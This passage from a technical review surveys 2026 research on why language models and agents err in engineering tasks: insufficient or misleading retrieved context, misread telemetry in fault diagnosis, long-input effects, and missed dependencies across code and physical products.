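Prior knowledge will probably help a model less with a company's private systems, because its training is unlikely to have covered them. But lucky guesses will still be common, because whether a table is safe to delete is a yes-or-no question, and the answer for most old tables is probably yes.

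These models date from 2024. Newer ones seem better at noticing that information is missing when the context shows it, as the newest agents did in Zhao and colleagues' flight-booking experiment. But those agents nearly always acted when nothing in the search results revealed the gap. Insufficient context often gives no sign of what is missing, as when thirty days of logs contain no trace of a quarterly program.

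### Misleading passages and off-topic passages

The obvious way to make a model abstain is to tell it to. Setiawan tested how far this works by putting the same questions to three models, of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, with four kinds of context. Each context had five passages:

- In the supportive condition, all five came from passages containing the answer.
- In the degraded condition, three did, and the other two were on related subjects.
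- In the missing condition, none of the five contained the answer.
- In the misleading condition, Setiawan edited a correct passage so that it gave a wrong name, date or number, and mixed it with four passages that contained no answer.

The models should answer in the supportive and degraded conditions and abstain when the evidence is missing or misleading. When told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, they answered at most 1% of questions with missing evidence. With misleading evidence, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the false detail that Setiawan had planted.

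The instruction is to check whether the context contains enough information, and a fluent passage with a wrong answer does. In Joren and colleagues' terms, the misleading context is sufficient. It is debatable whether the models were wrong to answer. They were instructed to rely only on the passages, no other passage contradicted the false one, and they could answer only 12.0% of these questions from memory. A careful human reader with the same five passages and no other sources would often have answered the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the instruction's limits than of a defect in the models.

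The models abstained on 81.7% of misleading questions that required two linked facts, but on only 52.4% of mostly single-fact ones. Setiawan suggests that they did better on the two-fact questions because a changed name often breaks the link between the facts, which makes the passage look inconsistent. If so, outdated engineering documents may be hard to catch, because a page that was once correct is usually internally consistent.

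*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) found the opposite failure in Llama 3.1 8B, which Setiawan also tested. The experiment used 37 distinct questions about well-known people and places. The model answered 83.7% correctly with no context and 77.6% correctly with unaltered passages from a search. With three true passages on other subjects, it abstained every time. The model could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory, but replied "Not enough information" when the search had missed the relevant page.

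Here too, the model was following the prompt, which told it to answer only from the context. The test without context had to drop that instruction, so the 83.7% is not a strictly matched comparison. Engineers want the model to rely only on the context when they ask about their company's own systems, but the same instruction prevents it from using knowledge it already has when they ask, for example, what a standard error code means. A single instruction about when to abstain is unlikely to suit both kinds of question.

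Fasolino also altered the retrieved passages. With one altered passage, the model lost 35.7% of the answers it had previously got right, and with three it lost 72.0%. It repeated a planted detail in only 10.8% and 15.2% of runs, respectively, so a large share of the lost answers were abstentions. This looks milder than Setiawan's result, where the same model answered 74.3% of the misleading single-fact questions, probably because Fasolino's other passages sometimes contained the true fact and some of the edits were clumsy, such as one that put the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany".

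A model can abstain without having detected a bad source. In 57.6% of the cases where Fasolino's model repeated a planted detail, it also declined to commit to an answer. An engineer who reads "the limit is 200 milliseconds, but there is not enough information to be certain" may remember only the number.

### Checking sufficiency before answering

Setiawan had models reason about whether the context was sufficient before answering, and found little benefit. The table gives the average share of questions that the three models answered under each approach. An ideal method would score 0% with misleading passages and 100% with supportive ones.

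| Approach | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reasoning about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Comparison with the model's answer from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Comparison of the passages with that answer | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Even the plain instruction to abstain has a cost. Of the answers it removed when the passages were supportive, 45.8% had been correct.

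Joren and colleagues instead gave the job to a separate model. On 115 examples that people had labelled by hand, Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised sufficient and insufficient context with 93% accuracy. Abstaining whenever the context was insufficient would have thrown away the many correct answers that models give anyway, so the researchers combined the label with the model's confidence in its answer:

risk of a wrong answer = σ(a + b·c + d·s)

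Here c is the model's confidence, and s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, and the weights a, b and d come from earlier questions with known answers. The system abstains when the risk exceeds a limit. The system's owner can set this limit lower for a production database than for a draft report.

This method was often more accurate than confidence alone when both answered the same number of questions. On one collection, it improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by over 5 points when the model answered about 70% of the questions. For another model on Musique, the best weight for sufficiency was zero, so the label added nothing. Training models to reply "I don't know" was less successful, because they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

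Another approach is to remove doubtful passages before the model reads them. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, did this with a minimum search score. Using questions whose source documents they knew, they chose a threshold that about 90% of correct passages would reach:

Pr(score ≥ threshold | the passage is correct) ≈ 0.90

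A threshold that accepts 90% of the correct passages can also accept many incorrect ones. Suppose a search returns 10 correct passages and 90 incorrect ones. If 9 of the correct passages and 27 of the incorrect ones reach the threshold, only a quarter of the accepted passages are correct. The paper sometimes describes the guarantee as meaning that 90% of the accepted passages are correct, which doesn't follow.

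Filtering had mixed effects on a small Llama model's answers, which a second model graded. The share of acceptable answers rose from 53.0% to 59.5% on one collection of expert questions, but fell from 65.3% to 49.7% on a collection of financial questions and from 78.4% to 69.2% on one built from device manuals. In the two collections where the share fell, the search had ranked passages badly, so the filter discarded useful ones.

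A team can test for this problem in advance by measuring how often at least one passage reaches the threshold. The expected rate was about 90%, and the three collections where filtering clearly did harm had the lowest rates, at 61.4%, 75.8% and 82.7%.

Geissler and colleagues also tried to predict whether a finished answer was consistent with its passages. They trained a classifier on the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each passage influences the next word. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones, was at most 0.77 on the kinds of questions it was trained on, and lower on others. The method also needs access to the model's internals.

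None of these checks establishes whether a passage is true. Setiawan's two comparison methods are meant to test that by asking the model the same question again without any passages. If the model is reasonably confident in its answer from memory, the system abstains when that answer differs from the one based on the passages. In the less strict version, it abstains only when a passage contradicts the answer from memory.

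Both methods caught most misleading passages, but they depend on the model already knowing something about the subject. On questions requiring two linked facts, one model had almost no confident answers from memory, and the comparison barely helped. The model answered 13.0% of the misleading questions with the comparison and 13.6% without it. The same would probably happen with a company's private systems, because the model has no independent memory of them. Setiawan proposes comparing several retrieved passages or running a second, independent search, but has not tested either. For an engineering team, the natural second source would be the current code or recent telemetry.

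## How models misread the evidence they are given

A model misreads evidence when it has the evidence in its context but draws a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. In the checkout example, the model would be misreading the evidence if it mistook the median reply time for an upper limit. A model can also give a wrong answer because it never found the deciding evidence, but that is a problem of retrieval rather than reading.

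### Telling misreading from missing evidence

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that shows how easily a symptom can look like a cause. In a demonstration shop, a configuration error cut off the inventory service, so the cart service could no longer reach it. Inventory produced no errors, but its requests fell from about 1,450 a minute to none. In the cart service's log, the number of lines reporting a refused connection to inventory rose from 43 to 609.

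One diagnostic agent, Flow-of-Action, blamed the cart, but its model, GPT-6 Luna, had never seen the log lines. The agent's program had matched the incident to a fixed procedure that didn't include reading logs, so the mistake doesn't show that the model confused a symptom with its cause. The same model correctly identified inventory as the cause when it could choose its own queries.

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied 154 wrong diagnoses by ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent. The agent investigated 500 faults in a train-booking system, once with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and once with Qwen 3.5. The researchers knew the route each fault had taken through the system, so they could list the queries that would have confirmed it. They then recorded which evidence the agent never looked for and which it found but misinterpreted. The table gives the share of each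 model's wrong diagnoses that had each failure, and one diagnosis could have several.

| Failure | Type | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't test the claimed link between two services | Not gathered | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Didn't check a named component's resources or state | Not gathered | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Didn't compare with a healthy period | Not gathered | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Confused the calling side of a request with the answering side | Misread | 86.0% | 61.5% |
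| Took the loudest anomaly for the cause | Misread | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Took silence or missing data for health | Misread | 30.0% | 44.2% |

Misreading accounted for 86.0% of Sonnet's wrong diagnoses (43 of 50) and 61.5% of Qwen's (64 of 104). Sonnet's share was higher because it gathered more of the evidence it needed, not because it misread evidence more often.

In hindsight, it is hard to tell whether a model misread its evidence or had too little of it. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, had GPT-5.2 diagnose 70 faults, of which it got 12 fully right. A second agent, which knew the right answers, then checked whether the evidence for them had been available. The faulty component had unusual metric readings in 69 of the 70 cases. This doesn't show that nearly all the failures were misreadings, because healthy components can have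 unusual readings too, and someone who knows the answer can often build a chain of evidence towards it that nobody could have picked out beforehand. Gopal and Krishnan therefore treat their count of ambiguous cases as a minimum, and some of the apparent misreadings were probably cases of insufficient context.

### The main kinds of misreading

A model can misunderstand what a metric means. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a fall in a memory metric as a sign of high memory use. Other mistakes are less obvious. If the checkout service's trace shows a request to the pricing service taking three seconds, the checkout service may have spent nearly all that time waiting for a response. Sonnet's most common misreading was to blame this kind of delay on the service that made the request.

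An error count of zero is also ambiguous, since a service that receives no requests produces no errors. Older statistical tools have a similar weakness. Two that Bi and colleagues tested gave high scores only to metrics that rose, so the collapse in the inventory service's requests ranked second to last among 373 metrics.

Models also mistake symptoms for causes. Suppose a web service logs "an error occurred in a downstream service", meaning a service that it calls. A model might name the web service as the root cause, even though that service only reported the problem. This mistake is most likely when the faulty component logs few errors and the components around it log thousands.

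A third mistake is to put events in the wrong order. In another of Riddell and colleagues' examples, memory alerts begin at 12:15, a data store starts a background save at 12:20, and the model concludes that the save caused the alerts. Instructions about order can also cause errors. Gopal and Krishnan's agent was told to prefer the earliest anomaly, since causes come before effects, but 53% of its estimated start times then fell on the edge of the 30-minute window it was examining, where no fault could have begun. The researchers suspect that the first readings in a window often still showed the effects of the previous fault.

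When the researchers deleted only this rule from the instructions, the share on the edge dropped to 15%, the median error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34, and the number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 11 to 19 out of 78. They ran this once and did not test the difference for significance. The explanation is still plausible because a reading at the start of a window shows only that the problem had begun by then.

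A model may also treat an outdated document as current, as Amazon's tool apparently did with the wiki page. Newer information can also mislead a model if it describes a different version. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) gives an example from a video game. In the 1996 game Pokémon Red, players must give a thirsty guard lemonade, but in the 2004 remake he wants tea. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that it needed the tea and spent "many, many hours" looking for it, evidently in the 1996 version, which has none. The wrong fact probably came from the model's training. Similarly, the latest manual for a database can be wrong for a company that still runs an older release, so a rule to prefer recent documents would not prevent every such error.

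The remaining two kinds concern what a model does with its first explanation. The first is early fixation, as when a model sees high memory use, investigates only memory, and never considers the network or disk alerts in the same list. The second is failure to revise. For example, a model decides that a data store has been discarding records, and still blames the store in its final answer after a tool result shows it working normally. Prompting a model to consider alternatives could help with fixation, because a fixated model may never see contrary evidence, whereas a model that fails to revise already has it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test of diagnostic agents, likewise describes agents that don't redirect their search after the evidence has weakened their first idea.

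### An experiment with 48,000 simulated faults

Riddell and colleagues designed their experiment to separate reasoning from finding and processing data. They ran standard anomaly detection on logs, metrics and traces from two systems and gave the models short alerts based on the results instead of the raw telemetry. They also drew up a map of each system showing which services call each other and which machines they run on. Each fault had a single cause. The model had to give its three most likely explanations, each with a component, a type of fault and the path by which the fault had spread.

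Six open models took part: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 billion and 32 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion), a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Command R+ (104 billion). The researchers compared three workflows:

- In Straight-Shot, the model read all the alerts and the whole map and answered in one pass.
- In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools to explore the map.
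- In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan, carried it out step by step and adjusted it along the way.

DeepSeek-R1 ran only in Straight-Shot because it could not call tools. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

The table compares the best score for the model's first explanation with the score for random guessing. MicroSS has 24 components and five types of fault. Online Boutique, a demonstration shop, has 60 components and 15 types of fault.

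| What the first explanation got right | MicroSS, best | MicroSS, guessing | Online Boutique, best | Online Boutique, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 36% | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Type of fault | 42% | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| Both | 31% | 2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

The best models clearly used the evidence, but their first explanation was still wrong about two times in three on MicroSS and nearly every time on Online Boutique. These figures overstate typical performance, because each is the best result from 16 combinations of model and workflow.

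Tools did not reliably help. On MicroSS, at least one of Qwen 3 32B's three explanations was fully correct in 36% of cases with Straight-Shot, 35% with ReAct and 30% with Plan-and-Execute. With the same three methods, Llama 3.2 named the right component in at least one of its three explanations in 31%, 23% and 5% of cases. Guessing would have achieved 30%. The 5% is a poor measure of how well the model read the evidence, because 77.3% of its Plan-and-Execute runs ended in execution errors such as reaching the step limit.

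### Which failures predicted wrong diagnoses

To examine how the models had reasoned, the researchers then read 170 outputs and built a list of 16 failures. They had GPT-5 check for these failures in 3,073 reasoning traces, which record a model's intermediate reasoning and tool calls.

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| General reasoning | Fabricated evidence; wrong order of events; unsupported causal claim; insufficient evidence; early fixation; invalid inference; self-contradiction |
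| Specific to diagnosis | Misread metric; symptom taken for cause; blaming one copy of a service without evidence specific to that copy; arbitrary choice of evidence |
| Procedure | Failure to revise; treating imagined tool results as real; excessive speculation; repetition without progress; arithmetic error |

The average trace had 4.6 failures in the Straight-Shot workflow, 4.8 in Plan-and-Execute and 5.1 in ReAct. The most common group consisted of fabricated evidence, insufficient evidence, unsupported causal claims and events in the wrong order. Arithmetic errors were rare. Misread metrics and confusion between symptom and cause varied little between models, which Riddell and colleagues attribute to a general lack of diagnostic knowledge. Procedural failures varied much more and were especially common in Llama 3.2 and the two Qwen models when they used tools.

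The task probably raised some of these counts, because even a model confident in one explanation had to supply two more. The researchers noticed models relying on weak evidence to do so.

To find out which failures mattered most, they compared traces with and without each failure:

risk difference = Pr(correct | failure present) − Pr(correct | failure absent)

relative risk = Pr(correct | failure present) / Pr(correct | failure absent)

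Four failures stood out: early fixation, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence, and failure to revise. Each was associated with a drop in correctness of at least 15 percentage points, and at least 45% in relative terms. For example, if models without the failure were right 40% of the time, models with it would be right at most 22% of the time.

All four concern which evidence the model looks at and whether it changes course, rather than what a single record means. Perhaps a model can recover from misreading one metric, but only if it keeps checking.

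Confusing symptom with cause was even associated with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring, which counted a case as correct if any of the model's three explanations was right and recorded a failure like this one if it appeared in any of them. A model could therefore misread the evidence in its third explanation and still get credit for its first.

These are correlations, and a difficult fault could cause both repetition and a wrong answer. The judge, GPT-5, may also have added some bias. Two authors checked 30 of its assessments and agreed very closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.92), but its instructions imply that it knew the right diagnosis. Although they told it not to mark a failure merely because the answer was wrong, knowing the right diagnosis may have made a search that ended in the wrong place look more like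 fixation.

Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that the failures they catalogued reduce accuracy. They added two defences against these failures to existing agents, one to ground the diagnosis in evidence and one to verify it. The failures became less frequent, and accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 points across the configurations they tested.

### Removing one kind of data

Riddell and colleagues also tested models on the faults with one kind of alert missing. Without metrics, models were typically 7 to 15 percentage points worse at finding the faulty component. Without logs, they were up to 13 points worse at identifying the type of fault, probably because log messages often describe an error in words.

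Removing traces, however, often improved the results. The share of fully correct explanations rose by up to about 7 percentage points, and the share with a valid fault path by up to 28. A path counted as valid if all its connections existed on the map, whether or not the fault had followed them, so the larger gain shows better use of the map more than better diagnosis.

The researchers offer two reasons for this. Trace alerts show which services call each other, and the models focused on those calls and neglected other relations, such as two services sharing a machine. The alerts were also numerous and noisy, which made rarer but more important signals harder to spot. This second problem may have more to do with the alerts than with traces themselves. An automatic detector produced the alerts by flagging unusual response times and status codes between pairs of services, and a single fault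 can disturb many pairs at once. A better filter might have made the traces useful.

Results from newer models also give little sign that more kinds of data make diagnosis easier. In Bi and colleagues' tests, an agent that queried telemetry with database commands had an accuracy of 95.6% on ten cases with only metrics, but 60.1% on 17 cases with metrics, traces, logs and system events. The 17 cases all came from two collections, though, which may contain harder faults.

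### How stronger models score

Riddell and colleagues tested open models because companies can run them on their own machines. Two of the models had no more than 4 billion parameters. Stronger models from 2026 do much better on comparable tasks. With Codex, the model writes its own analysis code.

| Test | Model and agent | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90 faults from eight public collections (Bi and colleagues) | GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex | 87.0% |
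| | GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 86.7% |
| | GPT-6 Luna with Codex | 68.9% |
| | Random choice | 5.5% |
| 500 faults in a train-booking system (Lu and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with ThinkDepth.ai | 90.0% |
| | Qwen 3.5 with ThinkDepth.ai | 79.2% |
| Four sets of faults from OpenRCA (Gopal and Krishnan) | GPT-5.2 with the OpenRCA agent | 11.4% to 29.4% |

The low OpenRCA scores come partly from stricter marking. The first two tests ask only for the faulty component. OpenRCA can also ask for the reason for the fault and its start time, which must be right to within 60 seconds, and a diagnosis counts only if every requested part is correct. Bi and colleagues also screened 542 cases before testing, removing those with problems such as several faults at once or no visible evidence of the fault, and 348 passed. Real incidents aren't screened this way, so 87% is probably too optimistic for a live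 system.

Stronger models seem to be more accurate mostly because they interpret the evidence better. GPT-6.1 Sol examined a smaller share of each system's components than GPT-6 Luna and queried the faulty one in only two to five more cases per hundred, but its accuracy was 14 to 18 points higher. Giving the same model more time to reason led it to make more queries and take 1.5 to 4 times as long, but raised its accuracy by only 2 to 4 points.

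Sol was also more consistent. Over three attempts at each fault, Luna succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about a third of the cases, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. Asking twice can therefore expose some of a weaker model's misreadings, but it would expose fewer of Sol's, because Sol usually repeats its mistakes.

These scores can count an answer as correct even when the agent misread the evidence. Lu and colleagues cite results from OpenRCA 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, in which agents named a correct component in 76.0% of cases but followed a verified path to it in only 61.5%.

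Models misread some evidence because they don't know what a particular system's readings mean, and more context can help a great deal with this. Gopal and Krishnan had a model study past faults with known causes and write rules about which readings point to which fault. On a separate installation of the same system, the rules raised the share of fully correct diagnoses from 14.1% to 35.9%. When the same model wrote rules from only the names of the faults and metrics, the share was 19.2%. The improvement therefore probably came largely from studying the past faults, although the difference between the two sets of rules was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method requires correctly diagnosed past incidents, and Gopal and Krishnan tested it on only one benchmark.

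### Long inputs and irrelevant material

The alerts in Riddell and colleagues' experiment fit in the model's context, but raw telemetry usually doesn't fit. Half an hour of telemetry in OpenRCA is about 2 gigabytes.

In 2024, people hoped that larger context windows would solve this problem. Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words), or about 700,000 words, when a typical limit had been 128,000 tokens. Breunig recalls the plan as putting everything into the context and letting the model sort through it. But research that year found that models often missed information in the middle of a long input. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) summarises this effect, which is usually called "lost in the middle".

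The models in that research are now obsolete, but the effect has not entirely disappeared. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on questions that depended on one supporting sentence, in inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Both models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle of the input. The result is striking because such inputs are short by current standards. However, the experiment didn't include the strongest commercial models.

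Newer tests suggest that models now find a fact in a long input more easily than they use it. *LEAPS* (2026) compared several skills on inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recall stayed fairly steady as inputs grew. State tracking, which means working out the current state of something after a series of changes, declined steadily because missing any one change makes the answer wrong. An engineering example is working out a setting's current value from a long history of edits. Learning a pattern from examples at first improved with length because strong models could use the extra examples.

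How well a model reads its evidence depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the input. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, mostly on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Frontier models did well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's performance fell sharply as the tasks got harder. So a model that can find one error code in a huge log may still fail to explain how ten entries in that log are related.

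Models differ widely in how well they read inputs longer than 128,000 tokens. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs of up to a million tokens. For most models, performance declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, but for some it then dropped suddenly. Models that reason before answering did better on average at every length. An advertised window of a million tokens is therefore a maximum input size, and little indication of how well the model will read an input that long.

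Longer inputs can also lead models to invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, a 2026 comparison of 26 models, found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models also made up answers more often about things the documents never mentioned. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.4%, and for Llama 3.3 70B from 41.7% to 53.9%. These are older open models, and one model in the comparison lost no accuracy. Still, if a similar model has the whole manual in its context, it may be more likely to invent a description when an engineer asks about a setting that doesn't exist.

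Longer inputs usually contain more irrelevant material, so it is hard to say which of the two does the damage. Bi and colleagues cite a finding that length alone can hurt even when retrieval is perfect. Breunig, on the other hand, emphasises irrelevant facts that influence the answer, which he calls "context confusion". For example, a log from an unrelated incident with the same error message could lead a model to the wrong service. (Irrelevant text may also affect how well a model checks its own answers, which is a question about confidence more than reading.)

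Selecting the evidence in advance can make the input much shorter. In Bi and colleagues' simplest method, a program prepared a package for each fault, containing only the metrics that had changed and summaries of the logs and traces, and the model answered in one pass. GPT-6 Astra got 82.2% right this way, not far below its 86.7% with Codex. But GPT-6 Luna failed all three attempts on 26% of the faults when it had only the package, compared with 14% to 16% when it could run its own queries. One likely reason is that the package sometimes left out evidence Luna needed, and Luna couldn't query for it.

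## How models miss dependencies

A model misses a dependency when it recommends a change to one part of a system and overlooks the effect on another. This can happen even when the model correctly reads every file in its context, because the search may have left out relevant evidence. That evidence is often in a part of the system that the request doesn't mention, like the slow tax service that checkout depended on in the earlier example.

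### Kinds of dependency

Some dependencies appear in files that a model can read, while others exist only in the running system or in people's heads.

| Kind | Example | Where a model could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and imports in code | The checkout code uses a function from another file | In the code |
| Links that exist only at run time | A program loads whichever modules a settings file lists | In the settings and the loading code together, or in traces |
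| Shared configuration and hosting | Two services compete for the memory of one machine | In deployment files, if they match the live system |
| Data formats | A finance program expects the date in the third column of an exported file | In the code of both programs, though neither has to mention the other |
| Physical parts and requirements | A contract limits how loud a pump's motor may be | In drawings, parts lists, contracts and test reports |
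| Unwritten agreements between teams | One team never restarts its database on the last day of the month, because another closes the accounts then | In no file |

Imports and direct calls are the easiest dependencies to follow because the code names what it uses. To see how well agents map the rest, *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) generated three small Python programs with known links between their files. About 67% of the links were import statements, 17% were function calls, 9% ran through a settings file, and 7% were cases where one file's output became another's input. An agent that only followed imports would miss about a third of the links. These proportions come from Sapunov's template, so a real company's software may have more or fewer hidden links.

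A model can also miss a dependency that is in its context. In Riddell and colleagues' experiment, the models focused on which services call each other and overlooked services that share a machine. Unwritten agreements are even harder to detect. A model can learn about the month-end rule only by asking someone, or perhaps by noticing a pattern in years of restart logs.

### A longer timeout

Suppose the engineer in the checkout example now wants to raise the time limit instead of lowering it. The limit is still 2 seconds, and the checkout service tries to reach the pricing service up to three times. Some orders fail at busy times, so the engineer asks a model whether 10 seconds would be safe. The model reads the checkout code and current metrics, sees that the pricing service nearly always replies within 10 seconds, and recommends the change.

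But shoppers' requests reach the checkout service through a gateway, a program that passes on traffic from outside, and the gateway cuts off any request after 15 seconds. If the checkout service doesn't pause between attempts, the longest it can spend waiting is:

worst case = number of attempts × time limit per attempt

before: 3 × 2 = 6 seconds

after: 3 × 10 = 30 seconds

Under the old limit, the service could make all three attempts with 9 seconds to spare. Under the new one, the first attempt can take 10 seconds, and the gateway then ends the shopper's request halfway through the second attempt. The checkout service may keep processing the order after the shopper has seen an error message and tried again. A limit below 5 seconds would have kept all three attempts within the gateway's limit.

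A quick test could easily miss this problem. If the pricing service takes 8 seconds to reply, all three attempts fail under the old limit, but the first succeeds under the new one. The change seems to have fixed the fault, and the new failure appears only when the first attempt gets no reply at all.

The 15-second limit is in the gateway's settings file, which the search did not return. The limit applies to all traffic, so the file does not need to mention pricing or checkout.

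### Why search by similarity misses them

Similarity search looks for files on the same subject as the request, but one file may depend on another because of how the system behaves, even if they cover quite different subjects. Returning more results doesn't reliably help, because a relevant file, such as a gateway's settings, may rank no higher than hundreds of irrelevant ones.

*The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026) tested this with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 30 tasks in one small web application. The agent worked with its usual tools, a list of files ranked by keywords, or a tool that looked up a file's neighbours in a dependency map. The table shows the average share of the necessary files that the agent opened or edited.

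| How the necessary files relate to the request | Usual tools | Keyword ranking | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share words with it | 90.0% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Chains of imports connect them to a file it names | 79.7% | 85.1% | 76.4% |
| They share no meaningful words with it | 76.2% | 78.2% | 99.4% |

Keyword ranking worked perfectly when the request contained the right words but barely helped otherwise, while the dependency map showed the opposite pattern. In one task, agents had to add a logger to the BaseRepository class. They also had to change database.py because it creates objects of that class, but agents without the map never opened the file.

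The 99.4% probably overstates the map's value, however. Paipuru chose the third group of tasks because the map could reach the necessary files, and prompted the agent to read every neighbour the map returned. An agent can also open a file without changing it correctly. Paipuru says that database.py shares no words with the request, but code that creates an object normally names its class, so a plain search for "BaseRepository" might have found the file. Paipuru also argues that vector search would fail in the same way, but didn't test it.

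Agents also skipped the map in 58% of the runs where they had it, including every run in the second group, despite an instruction to use it first. They used the map in every run of the third group, but only after Paipuru put a checklist at the end of the prompt.

### Replacing a motor

Physical products have dependencies that no file of source code records. Shilovitsky (2026), in *How A Correct AI Answer Can Still Be the Wrong Product Decision*, describes an assistant that an engineer asks for an equivalent motor. It finds one with nearly the same power, speed, torque, voltage, size and mounting, and recommends it with confidence. An invented parts list for a pump shows what such an assistant might have to work with:

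| Part | Revision | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Motor, 24 volts | B | 1 |
| Mounting bracket | C | 1 |
| Cable with connector | A | 1 |
| Motor controller | D | 1 |

The list shows that the motor shares an assembly with a bracket, a cable and a controller, so a careful model would check that the new motor fits all three. Shilovitsky's example includes at least five other dependencies that the list doesn't show:

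- A customer's contract may set a noise limit.
- The company may not have approved the supplier.
- The factory may lack the tool for attaching the new connector.
- The swap may invalidate a safety certificate.
- The new motor may not work with units already in the field.

Assume a model finds each of these five dependencies with probability 0.9. If the finds are independent, then:

Pr(finds all five) = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

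If a model has a 90% chance of finding each of five dependencies, and the chances are independent, it will miss at least one 41% of the time. To find all five 90% of the time, it would need about a 98% chance of finding each. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a model without access to purchasing records misses every dependency in them at once. With a 90% chance for each dependency, the chance of finding all five could be as high as 90%, if the model always finds all or none, or as low as 50%, if it never misses more than one.

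Shilovitsky argues that many failures blamed on AI models happen because people didn't give them the right context. He runs OpenBOM, which sells software for managing product data, and his cases are illustrations rather than documented incidents. He is right that a model can't account for a vibration test it has no access to. But certification and noise are ordinary concerns when replacing a motor, so a model could raise them even with only the parts list.

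### Tests of cross-file understanding

Many tests measure whether a model understands a dependency but not whether it can find one. *Repository Intelligence Graph* (2026) notes that in several benchmarks, the prompt already includes the relevant code from other files. A model can do well on these benchmarks without being able to find that code.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, ran the tests of 14 Python projects and recorded which files each one used. They then asked seven models to list those files. Two measures describe the answers:

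precision = correct files named / all files named

recall = correct files named / all files the test used

When the context contained only files that the test had used, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 95% but a recall of 36%. Almost every file it named was correct, but it left out nearly two thirds of the files it should have named. An engineer who checked each file on its list would find few mistakes and could easily conclude that the analysis was sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, at 56%, and gave exactly the right list in 21% of attempts.

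Part of the low recall may be due to the context limit of 20,000 tokens. If the files for some tests exceeded it, the models never saw all of those files. In a second task, the models were given the files involved and had to work out the value a test would produce. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 69.1% right on the first attempt, so having the relevant files is often not enough. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a current frontier model.

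Sapunov's experiment used somewhat newer models, which had to explore the programs on their own. Each program had 27 to 30 files, and the model could take 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching. GPT-5.3-Codex found 60% of the links and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 50%. Both found every link that ran through a settings file, even though no import statement shows those links. They found only 15% of the function calls.

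The scoring partly explains that last result. An answer counted only if the agent named the right two files and the right type of link, and agents sometimes confused calls with imports. The missed data links look more like a real weakness, since Sonnet found none of the 16 even though it had read the code that connects the steps.

Sapunov also gave two of the models all the files at once, with opposite effects. Compared with exploring the files, this lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, from 0.68 to 0.46, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.47 to 0.70. An agent can also lose track of links it has already found. Gemini 2.5 Pro once dropped 12 correct links between one report and the next. Sapunov calls all these results preliminary because each model had only one run per program.

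Most of this evidence comes from Python, but advanced models also struggled on DependEval, a benchmark drawn from 15,576 projects in eight languages, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

### The OpenLibrary patch

Missing a single dependency can make a code change useless. One change that Kaddour and colleagues had agents review was meant to include an identifier from Project Runeberg in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The change added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches from its search engine.

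The first reviewing agent gave the patch an 85% chance of success, noting that it treated the new identifier like the existing ones. A second agent, instructed to look for bugs, followed the data one step further to get_doc, the function that builds the response after the program fetches the fields. That function would still leave out the new field. This agent gave the patch a 25% chance of success, and the patch failed.

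This is a data-format dependency because the code that fetches the field and the code that shapes the output must agree on what a record contains. Both reviewers could read the whole project, so the first had access to the deciding evidence. The field resembled the existing identifiers, except that they also appeared in the output.

### What agents' changes break

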